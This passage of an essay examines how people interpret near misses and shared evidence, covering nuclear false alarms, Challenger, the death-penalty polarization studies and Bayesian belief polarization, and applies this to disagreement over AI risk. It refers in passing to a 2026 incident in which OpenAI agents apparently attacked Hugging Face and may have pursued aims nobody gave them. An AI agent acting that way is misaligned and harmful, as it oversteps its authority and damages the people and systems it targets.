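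False alarms at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which watches for missile attacks, produced a similar dispute. Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* recounts that on June 3, 1980, a display at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading towards the United States, and eighteen seconds later showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. In 1981, Phillips wrote in *How Likely Is 'Accidental' Nuclear War?* that five false alerts in two years showed the warning system was unreliable. A much later commentary published on Warrior Maven, a military affairs site, drew on a Senate report about the same alarms and concluded that claims of a near miss "appear to be greatly exaggerated".

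These two conclusions are compatible. Phillips was writing about how often the warning system gives a false alarm, and the later commentator about how likely a false alarm is to start a war. The danger depends on both. Five alarms in two years is 2.5 a year. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to war, the annual risk is about 1 in 400, but if the chance is one in a million, the annual risk is about 1 in 400,000. So most of the disagreement is about how likely a false alarm is to start a war, and the alarms that ended harmlessly are weak evidence about that, except that they count against very high values. If every false alarm had an even chance of starting a war, the probability of getting through five without one would be only 3%. At a one-in-ten chance, which would still be terrifying, it would be 59%.

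Ordinary accidents leave less room for argument. *Re-assessment of road accident data analysis policy* (2002), a report that applies research on nuclear meltdowns and similar disasters to driving, separates rare accidents with enormous consequences from common accidents with small ones. Car crashes are common, so people who disagree about whether a junction is dangerous can count the crashes there. Nobody can do that for nuclear war, so people rely on near misses and their own ideas of what those mean.

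### A success or a lucky escape

Plous's participants had opinions about the technology before they read anything. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University looked at how people interpret near misses that don't involve a long-running political argument. They define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that organisations learn little from such events because managers count them as successes and then feel safer.

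Their first study asked people to rate the manager of a space project. The manager made the same decisions, including the same mistakes, in every version, but the mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Participants, who included NASA employees and contractors, and students, rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one and well above the one whose mission failed.

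In other experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to choose between a safer and a riskier course on a simulated Mars mission. Everyone received the same figures on how often equipment failed, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk. Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people calculate from the risk they feel. A participant could know the failure rate and still feel safer because nothing bad had happened so far.

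This can be reasonable. If a machine has survived several dangerous trips, the official failure rate may be too pessimistic, and a sensible person would lower their estimate. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and didn't think it accounted for their results. Even if it did, a few lucky trips would justify only a small change, for the same reason that five harmless alarms are weak evidence about the chance of war.

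In later work, Dillon and Tinsley found that the description of a near miss can reverse its effect. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012), seeing a near miss as a disaster that did not occur led people to underestimate the danger and take fewer precautions, while seeing it as a disaster that almost happened led them to take more. The scenarios included preparing for a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling, and the pattern held among people with different amounts of real experience with such hazards.

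The participants made choices about imaginary situations, so they might behave differently with their own house or oil rig at stake. But Tinsley and colleagues could produce either reading of an incident by changing its description, whereas Plous found that people on opposite sides bring opposite readings with them. A person with no settled opinion may therefore adopt the reading of whoever describes the incident first. If nobody points out how close it came to disaster, most people will probably conclude that things are fine.

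The space shuttle Challenger is the standard warning against that lesson. It broke apart after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, because a rubber O-ring failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged O-rings after earlier flights. A reader commenting on Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015) summarised the reaction as "Since it didn't burn through completely, the mission was safe." The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission investigating the disaster, objected to a more technical version of this argument. On one flight an O-ring had eroded by a third of its radius, and NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all, so erosion was a clue that something was wrong, and nobody could infer safety from it.

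### Experts and close calls

NASA had some of the best engineers in the world, so expertise doesn't guarantee a good reading of near misses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a related problem in a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*. He asked experts on politics and history to judge claims that history had almost gone differently, such as the claim that a Cold War crisis had nearly become a nuclear war. Experts who were confident that nuclear deterrence is robust tended to reject such claims. Plous found the same pattern, but Tetlock found it in people who had spent their careers studying the subject.

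Tetlock also collected experts' forecasts and went back to the experts once the outcome was known. Many whose forecasts had failed replied that the event they predicted had almost happened. They accepted claims that something had almost happened more readily when the claims saved their forecast than when they threatened their theory. Tetlock's subtitle was "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right". The tendency was stronger among experts with a high need for closure, meaning they disliked ambiguity and preferred simple, definite explanations.

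Tetlock's favourite example, which he retells in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, is the end of the Soviet Union. In the early 1980s, American liberals feared that President Reagan's hard line would make the Soviet leadership more repressive, while conservatives thought the system could be contained but would never change. Then Mikhail Gorbachev introduced reforms that neither side had expected, and the country fell apart six years later. Yet nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, for instance, decided that American pressure had driven the Soviets to transform themselves.

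Experts can reasonably doubt that a disaster nearly occurred when a strongly supported theory implies that such a disaster is very hard to bring about. A physicist, for example, should not be impressed to hear that a perpetual motion machine almost worked. The double standard is harder to defend. An expert who demands documents and a detailed chain of events before accepting that a nuclear war nearly happened should demand the same before accepting that their own failed prediction nearly came true.

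### Normal accidents and high reliability

Researchers who study accidents have had their own version of the argument. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out normal accident theory in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, much of which came out of his work on Three Mile Island. Perrow thought two features make a system prone to disaster. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. The second is tight coupling, meaning that steps follow each other so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to step in.

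In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, several small failures will occasionally combine in a way that operators don't understand. While they work out what is wrong, they or the automatic safety systems may make things worse. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, not because they are frequent. He also thought that adding safety devices can backfire, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. Under his theory, some dangerous technologies can still be made safer. Air traffic control, for example, became safer when better organisation and equipment reduced its complexity and coupling.

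High reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts. They were struck by organisations that do very dangerous work but seldom have serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres. These organisations gave safety a high priority, kept backups for people and equipment, trained constantly, and let junior staff stop an operation if they saw a problem. According to this theory, good organisation can make up for much technical danger. Critics of Perrow similarly ask why, if accidents are inevitable in such systems, there aren't more of them.

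The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. This looked like a difficult case for Perrow because the military had enormous resources and every reason to be careful, and no American nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. But Sagan found in the records a long series of close calls, many of them unknown to outsiders.

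One false alarm took place during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm that also sounded at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm incorrectly, so the pilots there heard the signal to take off in nuclear-armed fighters and thought a war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, and stopped them.

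Another case shows what Perrow meant about safety devices. In 1968 an American bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland and contaminated the area with plutonium. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States stopped keeping armed bombers in the air the next day. Sagan points out that bombers flew near Thule partly to watch the American radar station there, so that commanders could check whether a sudden silence from the station meant an attack. This backup created a new way for a false alarm to happen. If the crash had set off a bomb and destroyed the station, commanders would have lost both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it, and might well have concluded that the Soviet Union had struck first.

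Sagan decided that normal accident theory explained this history better. Someone who prefers the other theory can still point out that the weapons never exploded and the war never came, which is how the supporters of deterrence in Plous's study read a single false alarm. In a reply called "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte also objected to how Sagan had set up the comparison. He and his colleagues had described how some unusually reliable organisations work, and had not promised that any organisation could eliminate accidents by copying them.

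I think Sagan's method is more useful here than his verdict.

He examined what had prevented disaster each time, whether the backups were truly separate, and whether the organisation learned anything afterwards. People who disagree about a technology can investigate all three questions.

### When "the safeguards worked" is the better inference

*Public Response to a Near-Miss Nuclear Accident Scenario Varying in Causal Attributions* describes an experiment in which 773 people followed a simulated loss of coolant at a nuclear plant. Depending on the version, a fail-safe design, an individual expert or a coincidence halted the accident, so the three near misses are very different evidence about the plant.

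Suppose a plant has three barriers, and a fault causes harm only if it gets past all of them. Each barrier fails one time in ten in a sound plant and half the time in a poor one. The barriers are independent, so one failing doesn't make the others more likely to fail. Now suppose a fault occurs and nobody is hurt.

| What investigators find | Probability in a sound plant | Probability in a poor plant | What the finding favours |
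|---|---|---|---|
| Only that no harm occurred | 99.9% | 87.5% | Sound plant, by 1.1 to 1 |
| The first barrier stopped the fault | 90% | 50% | Sound plant, by 1.8 to 1 |
| The first barrier failed and the second held | 9% | 25% | Poor plant, by 2.8 to 1 |
| Two barriers failed and the last one held | 0.9% | 12.5% | Poor plant, by about 14 to 1 |

The fact that an incident caused no harm is, by itself, hardly evidence of how safe a plant is. If the first barrier held and two more stood behind it, supporters can fairly say that the safeguards worked. They could truthfully say the same if only the last barrier held, but the incident would then be strong evidence that the plant is unsafe.

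A case close to the one in the last row occurred near Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, when a bomber broke up in the air and dropped two nuclear bombs. One of them went through most of the steps needed to explode. Parker Jones, a safety engineer at the Sandia weapons laboratory, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. It would be unreasonable to find it reassuring that this one safeguard worked.

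Opponents are also right to treat the breakdown itself as evidence. If a sound plant has a fault like this in one year out of ten and a poor plant in four years out of ten, the fault is evidence, by 4 to 1, that the plant is poor. If the first barrier then stops the fault, the incident as a whole still points to a poor plant by about 2.2 to 1. Supporters can reject this conclusion only if faults are about equally common in sound and poor plants. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may believe this. On their "fault-tolerant" view, breakdowns are inevitable but usually end safely, while on the opponents' "fault-free" view, any breakdown is a sign of danger. Engineers can check which view fits a particular technology by comparing how often faults occur at well-run and badly run sites.

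Independence is usually the hardest part to establish. Three alarms that share a power supply can all fail at once, and so can three inspections by people who share a mistaken assumption. Two unused barriers with a shared weakness offer much less protection than they appear to in the table. Planners can easily miss such a connection, as they did at Thule, where the aircraft that was supposed to check on the radar could have destroyed it.

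Luck shouldn't count as a safeguard, because nobody can rely on it next time. Human improvisation is harder to classify. The officer who drove onto the runway at Volk Field was quick-witted, but he counts as a safeguard only if the base could expect someone to be able to do the same on another night. The same test applies to the attack on Hugging Face, where most of the agents stopped, probably because an outside process ended their runs. That was luck if nobody had designed the process to stop an attack.

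## Does shared evidence push people further apart, and is motivated reasoning to blame?

Researchers still cite a 1979 experiment on the death penalty as evidence that facts drive people apart. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper showed the same research to students who supported capital punishment and students who opposed it. Both groups said afterwards that they held their views more strongly than before. The experiment had two separate findings, and only one has held up well.

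### Forty-eight students and two invented studies

Lord and colleagues surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm, consistent opinions on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two studies of whether it deters murder, one supporting deterrence and the other counting against it. One study compared murder rates before and after states introduced the death penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. The psychologists had made up both studies so that they could swap the results, with the before-and-after study supporting deterrence for some students and the comparison of neighbours supporting it for others. A difference in quality between the two methods therefore couldn't explain why supporters of the death penalty preferred the study that favoured deterrence and opponents preferred the other.

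For each study, the students first read a card giving only the result and rated how much it had changed their views. Then they read how the researchers had done the work and what critics said about it. They rated the study's quality and persuasiveness, wrote an explanation, and rated their change of view again.

The first finding was biased assimilation, which means judging evidence that fits one's existing view to be stronger than equally good evidence against it. The rating scale ran from −8 to 8. According to Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, who re-examined the experiment, supporters gave the pro-deterrence study 1.5 for quality and the other one −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. (Opponents didn't think much of either study, but they thought less of the unwelcome one.)

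The second finding was belief polarization. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

This movement in opposite directions appeared only at the second step. When students had seen only the results, both sides reported moving in the same direction. The pro-deterrence card moved supporters by 1.3 points and opponents by 0.4 in favour, and the other card moved them by 0.7 and 0.9 against. After reading the details and criticisms, opponents said the pro-deterrence study had made them more opposed to the death penalty. The extra detail had given them something to object to. The long August reports on the Hugging Face attack also gave readers plenty of detail to object to.

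Biased assimilation can be sensible, as when a physicist dismisses a report of a perpetual motion machine. Lord and colleagues criticised the next step, in which people draw undue support for their original view from mixed evidence. If I reject a study because it conflicts with what I already believe, I have learned very little from it and haven't gained a new reason for my belief.

### What people say about their own change of mind

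The polarization finding depends on students' own reports of how far their attitudes had moved. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) examined this finding in four studies using essays on two controversial issues. They found plenty of biased assimilation, and people who showed more of it also reported more attitude change. On capital punishment, the two sides again reported moving apart, and people who started with extreme views generally reported moving further.

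Benoît and Dubra's objection to relying on such reports also applies here. Guess and Coppock list several teams that revisited the 1979 experiment with this objection in mind, and write that none of the replications that compared people's views before and after found polarization.

Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that polarization happens but is infrequent. They distinguished people who polarize, moving from a moderate position to an extreme one, from people who start out neutral and form a moderate opinion. Their finding is compatible with the other replications, since a few people can become more extreme without moving the average. Their data also suggest that people in such experiments change because they think about the topic, whatever the evidence says, so arguing about the death penalty might change them as much as reading two studies of it.

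Another study, *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and Its Antithesis* (2010), measured 187 undergraduates' views on the death penalty before and after giving them arguments on one side only. It reported that opponents became less opposed, while supporters' views did not change significantly.

### Moving together and staying apart

Even with better measurement, the 1979 experiment would have lacked a control group, because every student read one study on each side. To learn how a piece of evidence affects people, an experimenter has to give it to some of them, chosen at random, and withhold it from others.

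Guess and Coppock did this with adults recruited online. They gave 118 people the same mixed evidence that the Stanford students had read, and got almost the same results. Both sides preferred the study they agreed with and said their views had moved further apart, by 2.6 points in one direction and 3.1 in the other. Several hundred other participants read different pairs of studies, such as two in favour of deterrence, two against it or two that found nothing either way. At the end, everyone rated how certain they were that the death penalty reduces crime, from 1 (very certain it doesn't) to 7 (very certain it does). The table shows the average answers implied by their estimates.

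| What people read | Supporters | Opponents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two studies finding less crime with the death penalty | 5.4 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| One study on each side | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Two inconclusive studies | 4.8 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Two studies finding more crime with the death penalty | 4.4 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Mixed evidence did not change the gap between supporters and opponents. People who read one study on each side sincerely reported having polarized, but they ended up as far apart as people who read two inconclusive studies. When both studies pointed the same way, supporters and opponents both moved in that direction. In each group, reading two studies for deterrence rather than two against it made a difference of about one point on the scale.

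This pattern is parallel updating, in which opponents' beliefs move in the same direction by similar amounts, so the gap between them remains. Coppock's later book, *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), defends this as the usual result of giving people political information. An observer could mistake the remaining disagreement for stubbornness, because two people who start far apart and take in the same evidence will still be far apart afterwards. Each may reasonably wonder what it would take to convince the other.

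The two groups didn't move equally on everything. The same change in evidence shifted supporters' approval of the death penalty by about 0.7 points and opponents' by only 0.2, too little to distinguish from no change. Many people presumably oppose executions for moral reasons, which a study of crime rates doesn't address. Similarly, an AI incident might change what people believe about AI agents without changing whether they want a slowdown.

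Guess and Coppock ran two other experiments. In one, 1,170 people watched videos about the minimum wage. Two videos in favour of raising it increased the wage participants wanted by about $0.60 an hour among opponents of an increase and $1.40 among supporters. Two videos against raising it lowered the wage both groups wanted. The other experiment showed charts about gun laws and gun deaths to a nationally representative sample of 2,122 Americans in June 2016, shortly after a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The charts barely changed people's overall views on gun policy. Guess and Coppock suggest that opinions were hard to shift in the middle of a national debate, which may also apply to experiments on AI in the weeks after a famous incident. Across all three experiments, 23 of 24 estimated effects were in the direction the evidence supported.

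These results are averages, so they could hide some people who moved the wrong way. The experiments also used short, artificial materials, and people probably defend their views better against a rival they have argued with for years. Still, if people with strong views generally treated contrary evidence as support, the experiments should have shown some sign of it.

Researchers have looked for the same effect in experiments on factual corrections. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a "backfire effect", in which a correction makes people believe the falsehood more firmly. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion became more likely to say that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran 36 versions of this experiment on a range of topics and, according to Guess and Coppock, found a backfire in only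 one. The effect may still exist in some cases, since Nyhan and others twice found that correcting a myth about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to get vaccinated.

Some recent results are even less favourable to the idea that opponents resist changing their minds. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which conversations with AI chatbots often moved opposition voters' preferences by ten percentage points or more.

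People often still disagree after seeing the same evidence, but their views move in opposite directions less often than the 1979 experiment suggests. So it is unsurprising that Cotra still disagreed with Kapoor and Narayanan after the Hugging Face incident made all three more worried.

### Harder on unwelcome evidence

The evidence for biased assimilation has held up. Guess and Coppock's participants rated studies they agreed with more highly, as the Stanford students had, even though their beliefs moved in the direction of the evidence. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning driven by the wish to reach a particular conclusion rather than to be accurate.

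The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account of motivated reasoning in a 1990 review. People sometimes want to be right and sometimes want a particular answer, and Kunda called the second aim directional. People with a directional aim still have to build a case that would persuade a reasonable observer, so they search their memory for helpful facts and choose rules of inference that give the answer they want. If they can't build that case, they give up the answer. Motivated reasoning should therefore be easiest where the evidence is ambiguous, as it is for most questions about the long-term risk from AI.

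Peter Ditto and David Lopez showed one way this can happen in an experiment published in 1992. Participants tested their saliva with a paper strip that they believed would show whether they had an enzyme deficiency linked to later illness. The strip never changed colour. People who had been told that this meant they had the deficiency waited longer before accepting the result, were more likely to repeat the test, and thought it less accurate than people who had been told that it meant they did not.

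People do something similar with arguments. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that participants spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, thought of more objections to them and judged them weaker. The political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber put more weight on emotion. In their model, as Guess and Coppock describe it, a political subject immediately triggers feelings stored in memory, and much of what people experience as weighing the issue is a search for reasons that fit those feelings.

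Dan Kahan and colleagues argued that intelligence can worsen disagreement over shared evidence. In their 2017 "motivated numeracy" experiment, American adults read a table of results in which the obvious answer was wrong. Some were told that the results were about whether a skin cream cured rashes, and others that they were about whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. People who were good with numbers did better on the skin cream question, but on gun control they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. The most numerate participants were therefore also the most divided over what the gun-control results showed. Kahan proposed that they rechecked the obvious answer, and found that it was wrong, only when they disliked it.

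The part about numeracy is now in doubt. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand repeated the test with a large representative sample of Americans, and in 2023 reported no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. This is a reason not to assume that AI researchers are especially good at fooling themselves because they are clever, but it doesn't suggest that being good with numbers protects them either.

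### Does the reasoner want the answer or merely expect it?

Tappin, Rand and Gordon Pennycook raised a more basic objection in 2020. Most of these experiments compare political opponents, who differ in what they already believe as well as in what they want to be true. A supporter of gun control who doubts a study finding that gun bans increase crime may be protecting a political identity, or may have read several studies that found the opposite and reasonably expect this one to be flawed. Both explanations predict the same answer, so researchers can't tell from it which is right.

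*Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the same problem with an election example. One analyst starts with a strong belief and adjusts it correctly after reading reports of irregularities. Another searches the same reports for anything that helps a favoured candidate. Both could reach the same conclusion, so the paper defines motivated reasoning by how someone reaches a conclusion, and proposes looking at which evidence they search for, use and criticise. Even this isn't decisive, because people also have good reason to check surprising results more carefully.

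The saliva test gets closer to an answer because Ditto and Lopez assigned the good and bad news at random, and participants had no political views about an enzyme they had never heard of. But healthy people could reasonably expect to be healthy, so they had reason to double-check a result that suggested otherwise.

The economist Michael Thaler separated the two explanations more neatly in *The Fake News Effect*. He asked participants factual questions on political topics, such as how immigration had affected crime. For each question, they gave a number they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying either that the answer was above their number or that it was below. The message came from either a source that always told the truth or one that always lied, and participants had to judge which.

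Suppose someone guesses that an answer is 100 and thinks it is as likely to be higher as lower. If they then get a message that it is higher, they should find that exactly as plausible as the opposite, and they learn nothing about whether the source is honest. But Thaler found that people trusted a message more when it favoured their own political party. Different prior beliefs can't explain this, because each message compared the answer with the participant's own best guess. The wish to reach a conclusion therefore does affect how people treat evidence.

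It is still unclear how much of any real disagreement motivated reasoning explains. A person might show a small bias on every question but disagree with their neighbours mostly because they have read different things. People can also move apart through errors that need no motive. *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2015) shows that this can happen when people with limited memories remember how they interpreted ambiguous evidence but forget that it was ambiguous.

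A later experiment by two members of the 1979 team supports this more innocent kind of explanation. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, returned to the death penalty studies and asked some students to consider, at every step, whether they would have judged the research the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This reduced the bias much more than asking students to be as fair as possible, presumably because they already thought they were being fair. Part of the problem was that they hadn't thought about the opposite result, though wanting a particular answer may be one reason people don't think about it.

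### What people conclude from AI failures

Hemesath and Tepe (2025), in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, applied the table of results to AI. They showed 2,464 German adults figures described as the results of safety tests. In one version, conventional cars had completed 223 rides without a dangerous technical failure and 75 with one, while self-driving cars had completed 107 without and 21 with. The self-driving cars were safer, since they failed on 16% of their 128 rides and the conventional cars failed on 25% of their 298. But someone who looked only at the number of rides without a failure would choose the conventional cars. Another version swapped the labels, so that the conventional cars were safer. Other participants saw the same figures for cars labeled A and B.

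Earlier in the survey, participants had said how they felt about AI. With the neutral labels, those feelings made no difference to how well they read the table. When the labels mentioned self-driving cars, people were much more likely to choose the right answer if it suited their attitude to AI. The same thing happened in a separate study that asked 1,692 people whether clerks or an AI system did a better job of issuing parking permits. Participants whose attitudes most favoured the correct answer did about 20 percentage points better than the comparison group, and those whose attitudes least favoured it did over 20 points worse. In a third case, about predicting which prisoners would offend again, unwelcome results made people less accurate, but welcome ones didn't noticeably help.

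This is the clearest evidence that people who like AI and people who dislike it can read the same record of failures differently. It is harder to say whether they misread it because they wanted to. The question about cars began "Based on this information" but asked which type "do you think is more reliable", so a participant who had read a lot about self-driving cars might have answered partly from that. Someone in a hurry who couldn't make sense of the table might have chosen whichever answer seemed more likely. Tappin's objection therefore applies here too, although it would do little to excuse an expert who misread a real safety report.

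The participants' views about regulation mattered much less than their general feelings about AI. Support for stricter government regulation had a clear effect only in the case about prisoners. This is a little encouraging because it suggests that people, at least in Germany, hadn't yet made AI's performance a test of political loyalty.

Other experiments have found mistakes that people could make regardless of how they felt about AI. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that people judge an AI system as they would a person. When it fails at something humans find easy, they conclude it must be bad at everything else, although AI systems often fail at easy tasks and succeed at hard ones. In a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, unhelpful answers reduced people's trust in it much more when they looked less like what a human would have said.

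People also blame AI systems for each other's mistakes. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) compared reactions to AI and human errors in four experiments, and found that an error by one AI system lowered people's opinion of other AI systems. This seems to happen because people think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its errors. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found a similar pattern in moral judgements. The inference is sometimes reasonable, because companies build their models in similar ways and the models may well share faults. But someone who generalizes from a failure at OpenAI to every AI system still needs to show that the others share its cause.

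Familiarity can make people more forgiving. The Week's *As the status quo shifts we’re becoming more forgiving* (2025) describes research in which people tolerated an algorithm's mistakes better, and judged humans more harshly for the same mistakes, when the algorithm was the established way of doing the job. Some people keep trusting a machine they have just watched fail. Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* describes a virtual reality experiment, led by the University of California, Merced, in which a robot got lost and admitted its mistakes. Nearly three in five participants still followed it into mortal danger in a burning building.

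Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes research that used the Hugging Face incident itself. The firm, which tests political messages, asked focus groups to listen to a script in favour of AI safety rules and turn a dial to show how they felt about each part. In late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August sessions, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the incident. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. The firm found that the new script worked with men and women of both ideologies, who no longer dismissed the future dangers as scaremongering.

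The incident appears to have moved liberals and conservatives in the same direction, as Coppock would expect, but the evidence is fairly weak. There was no control group, and Engagious had changed other parts of the script between July and August, including adding an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The participants also heard the story from one side, in a script meant to persuade them. Liberals and conservatives are also not the opposing sides in the dispute about AI risk. Nobody has run the more useful experiment, which would give the same neutral account of the incident to committed believers in the loss-of-control view and committed sceptics.

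A March 2026 survey of 89 people at a public discussion at Harvard of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that such people would be harder to move. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to come and was already very worried, so the exact figures are a poor guide to anyone else's views. But it makes sense that experts moved less, since they had probably already heard the arguments and had no reason to count them again.

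### Motives on every side

People who disagree about AI often explain their opponents' positions by what those opponents stand to gain. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, media researcher Johannes Klingebiel shared Khlaaf's suspicion of the word "rogue".

Every camp has a possible motive for its view. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look both powerful and responsible. Organisations that warn of catastrophe need donations, and their best-known members have staked their reputations on the danger being real. Professional sceptics also have reputations to protect. Security companies sell the protections that OpenAI lacked. The incident even created a commercial opening for companies that weren't involved in it. While under attack, Hugging Face found that it couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself, so it turned to Chinese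 ones. Platformer reports that Nvidia, which makes AI chips, then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools. Some of its members would presumably gain if people concluded from the incident that the world needs more open AI, but they could still be right about what Hugging Face needed that week.

Group loyalty can matter as much as money. Cohen (2003), in *Party over Policy*, found that people judged a welfare policy largely by which party they thought supported it, even when it conflicted with their usual principles. Opinion on AI may be becoming partisan too. Dolan (2026), in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*, reports that beliefs about AI's economic effects already tend to follow existing political divisions in North America, and that politicians could easily exploit this. Researchers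 and commentators have smaller groups to be loyal to. A member of the AI safety community who decided the danger was exaggerated would disappoint friends and colleagues, as would a well-known sceptic who decided it wasn't.

None of this shows that any particular person is reasoning badly. Soares, who expects disaster within years, has stopped saving for retirement, which is good evidence that he is sincere, but not that he is right. Even if Khlaaf is correct that the word "rogue" suits OpenAI's interests, the agents may still have pursued aims that nobody gave them, and the logs are the evidence for whether they did. Whether ordinary engineering would have prevented the attack, as she claims, also does not depend on what she might gain by saying so.

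A source's motives matter more when readers have no evidence to check. OpenAI claims that its public products' safeguards would have caught the agents, but the outside investigators didn't examine this, so readers can reasonably discount the claim somewhat. OpenAI's admission that it missed early signals deserves more trust, because a company has little to gain from inventing such a failure.

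## Can careful reasoners diverge after the same incident?

Two readers who trust OpenAI to different degrees can draw different lessons from the same OpenAI report, even if neither wants to reach a particular conclusion. The cognitive scientists Jern and colleagues worked out when such differences can move people's beliefs further apart, even when each person follows Bayes' rule perfectly.

### When a third variable matters

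Their simplest illustration is an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob look at the board and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is. *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, an earlier paper by Jern, Chang and Kemp, gives a similar example in which two managers learn that an employee scored 50 on an aptitude test. The manager who knows that the maximum is 60 thinks better of her, while the one who assumes it is 100 thinks worse of her. In both examples, two people reason soundly from the same evidence but reach opposite conclusions because one of them is wrong about a background fact.

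In general, two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis have the same likelihood ratio, so they must move in the same direction however far apart they start. This remains true if they disagree about something else that affects the evidence only through the hypothesis. For example, they might disagree about how fast AI will improve, and therefore about how hard it will be to control. If the speed of progress affects the chance of a breach only through how hard AI is to control, a breach will still move them in the same direction. They can move in opposite directions only if a third variable affects the evidence in some other way, as the colour of Smith's pieces does.

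Many psychologists had assumed that people who see the same evidence can sometimes reasonably move towards each other, but never apart. Jern and colleagues showed that this can't be right. One person's confidence can reasonably rise while the other's falls only when there is a suitable third variable, and then the two can move either closer together or further apart. When the researchers generated random probabilities for situations with such a variable, their simulated reasoners moved apart in between 5% and 12% of cases, so divergence was uncommon but not extremely rare.

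### An experiment with invented diseases

Jern and colleagues then tested whether real people behave like this, with 417 participants recruited online. Each participant saw a chart showing how many of 1,000 earlier patients had each of four invented diseases. Two diseases (L1 and L2) belonged to one class and two (Y1 and Y2) to another. Participants judged which class a new patient's disease belonged to and said how sure they were. They then saw two contradictory test results and judged again.

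Suppose a patient has one of four diseases: Y1 or Y2, which belong to class Y, or L1 or L2, which belong to class L. A doctor gives Y1 a 40% chance, Y2 25%, L2 30% and L1 5%, so class Y has a 65% chance. Each test identifies the right disease 70% of the time and indicates each wrong one 10% of the time. One test now indicates Y1 and another indicates L1. They can't both be right, and L1 was always unlikely, so the doctor should mostly dismiss the second test and raise the chance of class Y to 82%. A second doctor, who started with the Y and L probabilities swapped, should lower the chance of class Y from 35% to 18% after seeing the same two results.

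One group of participants saw tests of this kind with a more lopsided chart, and should have become more certain of their first answer. A second group saw a test for the more common disease in the class they doubted and a test for the rarer disease in the class they favoured, and should have become less certain. A control group saw tests that named only the class, and shouldn't have changed their minds. Before answering again, some participants also had to say which of the two tests was more likely to be accurate.

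Among those who had to choose between the tests, 43% of the first group became more certain, compared with 22% of the control group. In the second group, 63% became less certain, compared with 39% of the control group. When people weren't asked to choose, the differences were in the same direction, but the most common response in the first group was to become less certain, which was a mistake. The experiment shows that people strengthen their beliefs more often when they have a good reason to, even on a subject nobody cares about, but it doesn't show that they are good at this kind of reasoning.

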